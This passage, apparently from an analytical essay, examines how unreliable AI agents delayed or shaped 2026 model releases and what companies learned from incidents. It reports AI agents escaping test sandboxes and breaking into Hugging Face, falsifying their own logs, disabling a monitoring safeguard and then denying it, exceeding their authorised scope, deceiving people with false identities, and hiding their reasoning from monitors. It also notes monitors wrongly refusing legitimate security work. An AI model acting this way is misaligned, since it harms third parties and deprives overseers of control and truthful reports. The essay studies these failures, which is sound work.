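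Outside testers had warned OpenAI as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises with its cyber safeguards switched off. To solve an exercise, Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside its permitted targets and created false identities to deceive the people who ran them. It often asked for permission, got an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as consent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data far less often than its predecessor. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo therefore did not consider the good results substantial evidence of how the model really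 tends to behave.

OpenAI wrote that it was confident in deploying Astra, even though the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Progress on one kind of reliability thus helped to justify a release while another safeguard was getting weaker, much as Dai feared. His theory fits less well in another respect, because OpenAI's leaders could see the problem and explained it publicly.

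OpenAI did not cite a rival as a reason for the September launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to be the top priority, and Pachocki said the company had to be willing to slow down when it lacked confidence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. When OpenAI released a later version in November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. Competitive pressure is therefore likely, but no document or named witness shows that it determined the September date.

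Astra's dangers had a clearer effect on who could use it, and for what. Some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers later, while people on the free and cheapest plans got none. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and planned to start a programme for defenders later. It also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and ran monitors that could halt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these monitors might stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Fortune (2026) gave the example of a user who asks for help finding and patching a flaw, and is refused because Astra misclassifies the request as an attack. If OpenAI could tell defenders from attackers more reliably, it could open the advanced hacking features to more people.

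In late September AISI published a fuller report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which found that Astra carried out such attacks considerably more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Stating explicitly that everything else was off limits made the attacks much rarer but did not end them. OpenAI had published the main finding at launch. The comparison casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-behaved model so far, although Astra had taken no forbidden short cuts in OpenAI's own test. The two tests offered different opportunities to break the rules, and a more skilful model may complete attacks that a weaker one would have to abandon. The AISI team acknowledges that Astra may also have behaved worse because it suspected a simulation. On 9 September OpenAI had added a warning to its account that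 a test without failures does not prove a model reliable elsewhere.

In December AISI reported that Astra could take over a hardened imitation of a company network, which its predecessor never managed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes, however, that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake had made the attack easier. The result supports OpenAI's decision to treat the model as dangerous, but the test measured skill and provides little evidence about whether Astra obeys.

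OpenAI knew when it launched Astra that the model sometimes altered safeguards and misreported its work. On 6 October, during a coding task inside OpenAI, Astra removed a safeguard that monitored it, then denied doing so when asked. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*, which relies on a post by the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams, reports that the company found no outside parties affected. OpenAI updated the system that reviews its agents' commands so that it would detect and block attempts to disable monitoring.

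OpenAI has not repaired the weakness in monitoring. In September it promised not to accept further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary as saying that the new version is better at evading this monitoring in some tests. The new version was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

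Astra would probably have launched earlier if it had been more reliable, because OpenAI spent part of August building protections that a safer model would not have needed. OpenAI never published its original launch date, so the delay can't be measured, but it seems to have been weeks rather than years. A more reliable Astra would also have reached more people with fewer restrictions. The effect on damage is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI has published rates from tests and simulations but no count of serious failures in actual use since September.

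## Launches that were stopped, delayed or restricted

Developers have sometimes gone further than OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra by withdrawing a system within days, limiting it to approved customers or cancelling it. These cases are evidence against the inevitability premise, but some are much weaker evidence than others. If a company holds back a chatbot and its customers switch to a rival's, the public still gets a similar system at about the same time.

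### Four earlier cases

On 15 November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles, and the website warned that it could make things up. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and scientists complained that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Meta took the demonstration down after two days but left the model's weights online, so anyone with the right equipment could still run it.

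Thirteen days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references but was still an immediate success. Meta had offered its model as a tool for science, where a false reference defeats the purpose. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and promised much less, which may be why the public was more forgiving.

Anthropic could have launched a chatbot before either of them. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. Amodei has put the delay at roughly six months. The full wait was longer, so his figure presumably excludes ordinary launch preparation. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid speeding up the AI race by showing off what the best models could do, and had little to do with faults in Claude. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed,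 in large part because of ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, but couldn't prevent it.

In January 2025 Apple switched off a feature that iPhone customers were already using, AI summaries that condensed several notifications from news and entertainment apps into a line or two. The BBC had complained after a December 2024 summary of its headlines included a false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final. Apple brought the summaries back in September 2025 with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. Google meanwhile kept extending its own AI summaries in search. A plain reliability fault kept Apple's feature off for about eight months, though Apple also had little to lose by stopping, since few people choose a phone for its news summaries.

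In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only approved organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Work on honesty would not have hastened the release, since a more honest Mythos would have been just as useful to an attacker. Holding Mythos back may also have achieved more than holding back the first Claude did, because if Anthropic really was months ahead, customers could not get the same abilities elsewhere.

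### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less help from people.

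Internal tests found that the model went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. They also found that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. The first fault is a failure of robustness and the second a failure of honesty, so the case is a clear example of unreliability stopping a release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the first fault was hard to avoid. The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her as saying that the company had to find the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model "hits friction". For example, an agent that has to update a website but lacks the password might search somebody's files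 for it instead of giving up. Training that discourages giving up can therefore encourage a model to exceed its scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model.

Outside scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but had little information to judge it by. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose maker knows its brakes sometimes fail. He says OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says companies should not make such decisions entirely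 through their own voluntary processes.

The cancellation covered only the public release. According to ITPro, OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the year's incidents with rogue agents happened during companies' own evaluations, not during customer use.

A day after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that the model nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also advertised the model's better behaviour. The failure rates below come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

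| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests, so the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed can't simply have been to behave as well as the best model already on sale. OpenAI may compare each model with its predecessor, which would fit both decisions, since the new Sol had improved and the new Astra had got worse. It may also be stricter with models that can do more damage.

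OpenAI launched the next Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra. On 26 October, OpenAI published safety tests for another model of the cancelled generation in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

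Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index with 62 points, behind Fable 5.2 with 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. In early November, a business that wanted the strongest available agent could buy it from one of OpenAI's competitors.

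It is much less clear that OpenAI repaired the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of what the company calls "blocker deception". OpenAI had cancelled one model partly because it misreported its work. It released the next even though the summary that thezvi quotes showed a closely related fault, leaving out known obstacles, getting worse. Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within its scope much better, or left out less than the cancelled model had. OpenAI may also have become less strict once its rivals had moved ahead. Without failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

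### The training pauses

A company can also stop before it has a finished model to release. In early September Anthropic became the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had paused some training because of rogue agents. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. It adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

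OpenAI paused again later in September, after an agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models, and stopped using them with tools, until it had further precautions in place. The model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

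Pausing training also delays the developer's own use of the model, which withholding a release cannot do. In both companies' cases, the trigger was an accident that had made the risks embarrassingly visible.

### Anthropic's November announcement

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next one. Releases would stay on hold until Anthropic was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend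 it if progress by January was not good enough.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

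Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier, and its share price rose despite the delay. It was up about 7% when the market opened and 15.9% at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had little to do with safety. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy. Still, the rise is a counterexample to the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a six-week delay.

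Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

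Customers would have noticed very little, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, and both remained available on the same terms. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first among programming agents on another Artificial Analysis index, according to Google. Anthropic therefore stopped releasing new frontier models for a time just after updating its best products, while Google continued releasing them.

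Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public false claim. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, but also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had listed it as a business risk in a prospectus for investors on 26 October, and a company can get into legal trouble for lying in a prospectus.

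### Models that never come out

The longest delays may involve models that the public has hardly heard of. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said these models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

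Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers would find technical solutions, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Both companies told Mills that they might slow down, and OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements. The account relies mostly on anonymous sources, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But if it is roughly right, unreliability was holding back the most capable models at both companies indefinitely, which is stronger evidence against the premise than any six-week delay.

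The companies were still using some of these models. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to help produce what he presented as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. OpenAI's unreleased models had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. If a developer kept its strongest models inside the company and sold only products made with them, customers would receive the models' work without having access to the models. Better reliability would then affect how much the company entrusted to the models internally.

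### What goes unreported

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a fault stops a release, because companies announce only some of their decisions. When a company quietly replaces a model that failed its tests with a better version, the public doesn't see the failure. The launches that went ahead are all visible, so a list based on public reports probably makes deployment look more inevitable than it is. Companies also rarely announce that executives refused a staff request for a delay, which biases the list in the other direction. Such refusals usually become public only through leaks, as they did with Google's Bard.

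Companies also choose which reason to give, and caution sounds better than a shortage of computing power or a disappointing product. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra three days after reporting that an agent had evaded its network restrictions, when a launch with known problems of scope would have looked especially bad. Anthropic made its November announcement after more than 100 people had protested outside its offices and a coalition of critics had declared it unsafe. The stated reasons may still be true, but the timing suggests that the same fault might not have stopped a release when the company was under less scrutiny.

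Evaluators inside the companies could keep a better count, including of models that never had a public launch date. Both companies have promised such evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have so far received less access than promised.

The reasons given for these decisions matter to the dispute over reliability work, even if they are only partly true. Critics of that work need cases in which a lack of honesty or robustness kept a system from the public. Galactica, Apple's summaries, GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models that Mills describes all qualify. The first Claude doesn't, because Anthropic held it back to avoid speeding up the AI race. Mythos Preview and the November pause on releases were mainly about misuse, and the training delay was partly about theft. Teaching Claude to admit its mistakes would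 have removed none of those obstacles, although building a better misuse detector might have.

### Repairing the fault that holds a model back

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI in October 2026 has found a way to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope. Would she do good by handing it over? The break-even formula roughly estimates the value of a launch delay. A fault that keeps a model off the market for six weeks, about 12% of a year, prevents about 12% of that year's harm.

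In the formula's first example, which uses invented numbers, the repair cut the harm per use from $0.60 to $0.20. The fault would have to block the model for eight months of the year for leaving it unrepaired to prevent as much harm as repairing it. In the less favourable example, where faults the researcher can't fix cause most of the harm, the repair cut the harm per use only from $1.50 to $1.10, and a fourteen-week delay would prevent as much harm as the repair. A six-week delay is well short of both thresholds. But if the fault would have caused a six-week delay, the repair in the second example would do net harm if it also increased use by more than about a fifth.

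The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the delay would have been six weeks without her. In the real cases, people inside the company were working to end the delay. If everyone had stopped working on the fault, the company might have held the model back for years, and the critics would be right about the repair. Or it might have given up waiting after a few weeks and released a faulty model. The second possibility better fits GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released while still poor at reporting obstacles, and Apple's decision to bring its summaries back with a warning. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that a delayed release can go ahead before anyone has fixed the fault.

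The delay also prevents less harm than the formula assumes, because customers keep using other models while they wait. In October they had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's models, all of which had faults. The delay prevents only the difference between the harm the held-back model would have done and the harm its substitutes do. That difference may have been modest for GPT-6.1 Astra, a somewhat more capable model in a crowded market. It would have been much larger for Mythos if nobody else could offer a model as good at breaking into computers.

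Her effect on the launch date is likely to be tiny. If 100 people need six weeks to clear an obstacle, and the work divides evenly, one more person of equal ability brings the date forward by about ten hours. She has more influence over whether the fault is actually fixed. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may leave the underlying problem in place. The company then loses its reason to wait, and users get the same behaviour in situations the tests didn't cover. She could find out whether her method had done more than teach the model to pass the tests by trying it on new tasks, written by people who had no part in the training.

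The case for holding back is strongest with the models that Mills describes. They are so far ahead of anything on sale that nothing else could take their place, and their makers don't yet know how to control them. Dai's warning applies to these models because stopping one from exceeding its instructions could leave researchers less time to study its hidden reasoning. Before handing over the repair, she would want to know whether the company has a separate test for the hidden reasoning, and whether the model can go on sale if it fails that test.

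## Learning by releasing: company policies and incident reports

The main argument for iterative deployment, which OpenAI has defended in changing forms since 2019, is that releasing a model is one way for a company to find out what is wrong with it. If early release exposes faults while they can still do little damage, then critics who object that reliability work leads to earlier release are counting a benefit as a harm.

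### From GPT-2 to safety cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had trained and published a model of the same size. The delay let outsiders study the smaller versions before OpenAI published the largest.

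Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader case in his February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond". He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems generally smarter than humans. He argued that a gradual transition would give governments and the public time to adapt, and that OpenAI would learn more from a series of releases than from trying to get everything right at once. He also said OpenAI would significantly alter its plans if the harms of release, including a less safe race to build AI, came to outweigh the benefits.

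In March 2025 OpenAI published a statement on safety and alignment in which it reinterpreted its caution over GPT-2 as a result of its old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the statement was strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them. The assumption of continuity matters most here, because lessons from one system are of little use if the next behaves quite differently.

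By July 2026 OpenAI was using the word "deployment" even for monitored use of a model by some of its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built to work alone for very long periods. In one test OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, although the benchmark's rules asked for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted publicly. After several failures of this kind OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and gave the model more training. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then restored staff access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

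Two months later OpenAI was asking for more evidence in advance. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company now wanted evidence of safety before its own staff used a model for practical work, whereas in 2023 Altman had expected much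 of the learning to come from public use.

### What the argument needs

After a developer releases a system, people use it in ways its testers never thought of, and some run into faults and complain. The developer repairs the faults and writes tests for them, so the next system starts out better. Schools, employers and lawmakers also get used to a weak system before a strong one arrives. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, much of this cycle happened within days, because users immediately noticed the flattery, which the company's tests had not measured.

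Much of the appeal of learning by releasing is that wide use reveals rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a product with 100 million uses will produce about 100 cases. But those cases happen to real people, which may be acceptable if each one is an embarrassing answer but terrible if each is a wrecked business.

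The argument therefore depends on several conditions:

- Somebody notices the faults and tells people who can act on them.
- The damage is small or reversible.
- The developer has time to make repairs before the next release.
- What it learns from one system still holds for a stronger one.

Some of the best recent evidence about these conditions comes from systems that companies were still testing.

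### The break-ins of 2026

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on several models in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that protect its products to measure the models' full skill. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. An internal research prototype not intended for release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

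Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

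OpenAI had unknowingly set many of these agents impossible tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Many of the agents already had an answer that would have earned them a pass, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in gained them nothing. A few agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

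This was a reliability failure, because an agent that had learned to stop and report when a task is impossible would have had no reason to attack anybody.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR said that every important redaction was explained. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI handled the attack.

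OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

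Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by Meta's Muse model during a security test and three by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

### How well the conditions held

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before the attack, but the warnings did not reach anyone who would stop the work. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)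 that the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for longer. The earliest happened in April, but the company didn't find them until late July, and the two victims it managed to reach had not detected anything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, which would make it harder for a company to overlook or hide a fault.

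A public release adds millions of observers, but they can report only what they can see. During the July attack, agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that they succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that all of the successful falsifications were small. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but learning from use becomes much harder if a system can alter the evidence of what it did.

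Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but nobody could guarantee that every copy of its private data was gone. OpenAI had already been unable to fully undo a leak by its long-running model. It quickly closed the model's public post, which described a better way to train a small language model, but other participants in the benchmark had read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also adopted the idea, and credited the source, while another company was testing the model. The leak was useful and harmless, but a dangerous method would have spread just as easily.

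Amodei thinks the July attack did little economic damage because the agents weren't capable enough to do more. He warned in September that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, offered in support of a policy he wants. If he is even partly right, though, the accidents that companies learn from are quickly becoming more damaging.

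OpenAI repaired the compromised service on 5 and 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on the 7th, but by the 8th agents had reached the internet again by a different route. It paused for longer after another escape on 20 September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. A company can take more time for repairs, but this slows its research, and its rivals don't have to slow down at the same time. OpenAI took nine months to release one model in 2019, but in 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and cancelled another model in between.

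The hardest condition to judge is whether lessons carry over. On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since staff had started using the model again. The same day, its investigators linked the company's own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The two reports are compatible because OpenAI's monitors covered most staff use of coding agents but did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI had not yet applied the lesson throughout the company, let alone to a stronger generation of models.

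Experience with earlier models can also be a misleading guide to stronger ones. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, whereas the long-running model often kept looking for a way round it. The earlier models had barely tested the restrictions, so experience with those models had shown little about how strong the restrictions were. Aircraft engineers don't have this problem, because aircraft parts don't search for ways around a repair, but agents that had lost one route to the internet found a second within days.

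There is some evidence on the other side. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened. The September escape was a fairer test because it was new. Monitoring flagged it within minutes, while in July OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice. A person began reviewing the September alert three minutes after it was raised, though the run went on for hours.

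Anthropic's incidents also offer a little encouragement. The oldest of the three models involved recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while the newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three unplanned cases, each in a different scenario. OpenAI is similarly cautious about its repairs, writing that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

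### Harm before any release

A rule against releasing unsafe models to the public would have prevented none of these break-ins. The models were under test, and OpenAI's main one was never going to be a product. Yet much of the dispute over reliability work treats release as the point at which risk begins. The break-even formula has the same gap, since it counts no harm at all if the developer doesn't deploy the system. A better version adds a term T for harm done during training and testing:

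H = T + d × N × (pL + r)

If a company cancels a release, d falls to zero and T remains. This strengthens the case for some reliability work, such as teaching agents to stop at an impossible task. That lowers T whether or not the company releases the model, so this part of the benefit doesn't depend on the inevitability premise. Critics can answer that T isn't fixed. Companies train and test models largely because they expect to sell products, and if reliability makes those products more profitable, the profits also fund more training.

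The technique also has to work under test conditions. Developers switch off filters and monitors when they measure dangerous skills, so only secure test environments and behaviour trained into the model can help during those tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks. A model may therefore be much more dangerous per task in the laboratory than in customers' hands. It could still cause more accidents after release if customers gave it more than 100 times as many risky tasks.

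Company policies were slow to reflect this. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi noted with approval that OpenAI's first version, in 2023, had separate risk thresholds for deployment and further training. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was dated May 2026, less than two months before the attack, and its risk procedures applied to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". In August OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. In direct response, it now requires a review before internal use.

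### Clauses about rivals

Companies seldom cite a competitor to explain a launch, but two mention competitors in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

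This reasoning applies the inevitability premise to safeguards. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from somebody else, refusing to provide it prevents less harm. The flaw appears when several companies reason this way. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 10 on some scale and a fourth releases a similar system with safeguards worth 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. All three would still meet the last condition, but the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

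METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model behaves similarly, taking precautions that depend on the size of its lead.

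These clauses show that both companies expected competition to strain their commitments and were willing to say so publicly. The admission is credible because it was embarrassing, especially for Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution. But the clauses can't show that a rival caused any particular decision, because the companies could have had other reasons for including them. Lawyers like to keep options open. A California law in force since January 2026 also allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which is a good reason to promise less even without competition. And a company that wanted to move faster anyway could use a reckless rival as a respectable excuse.

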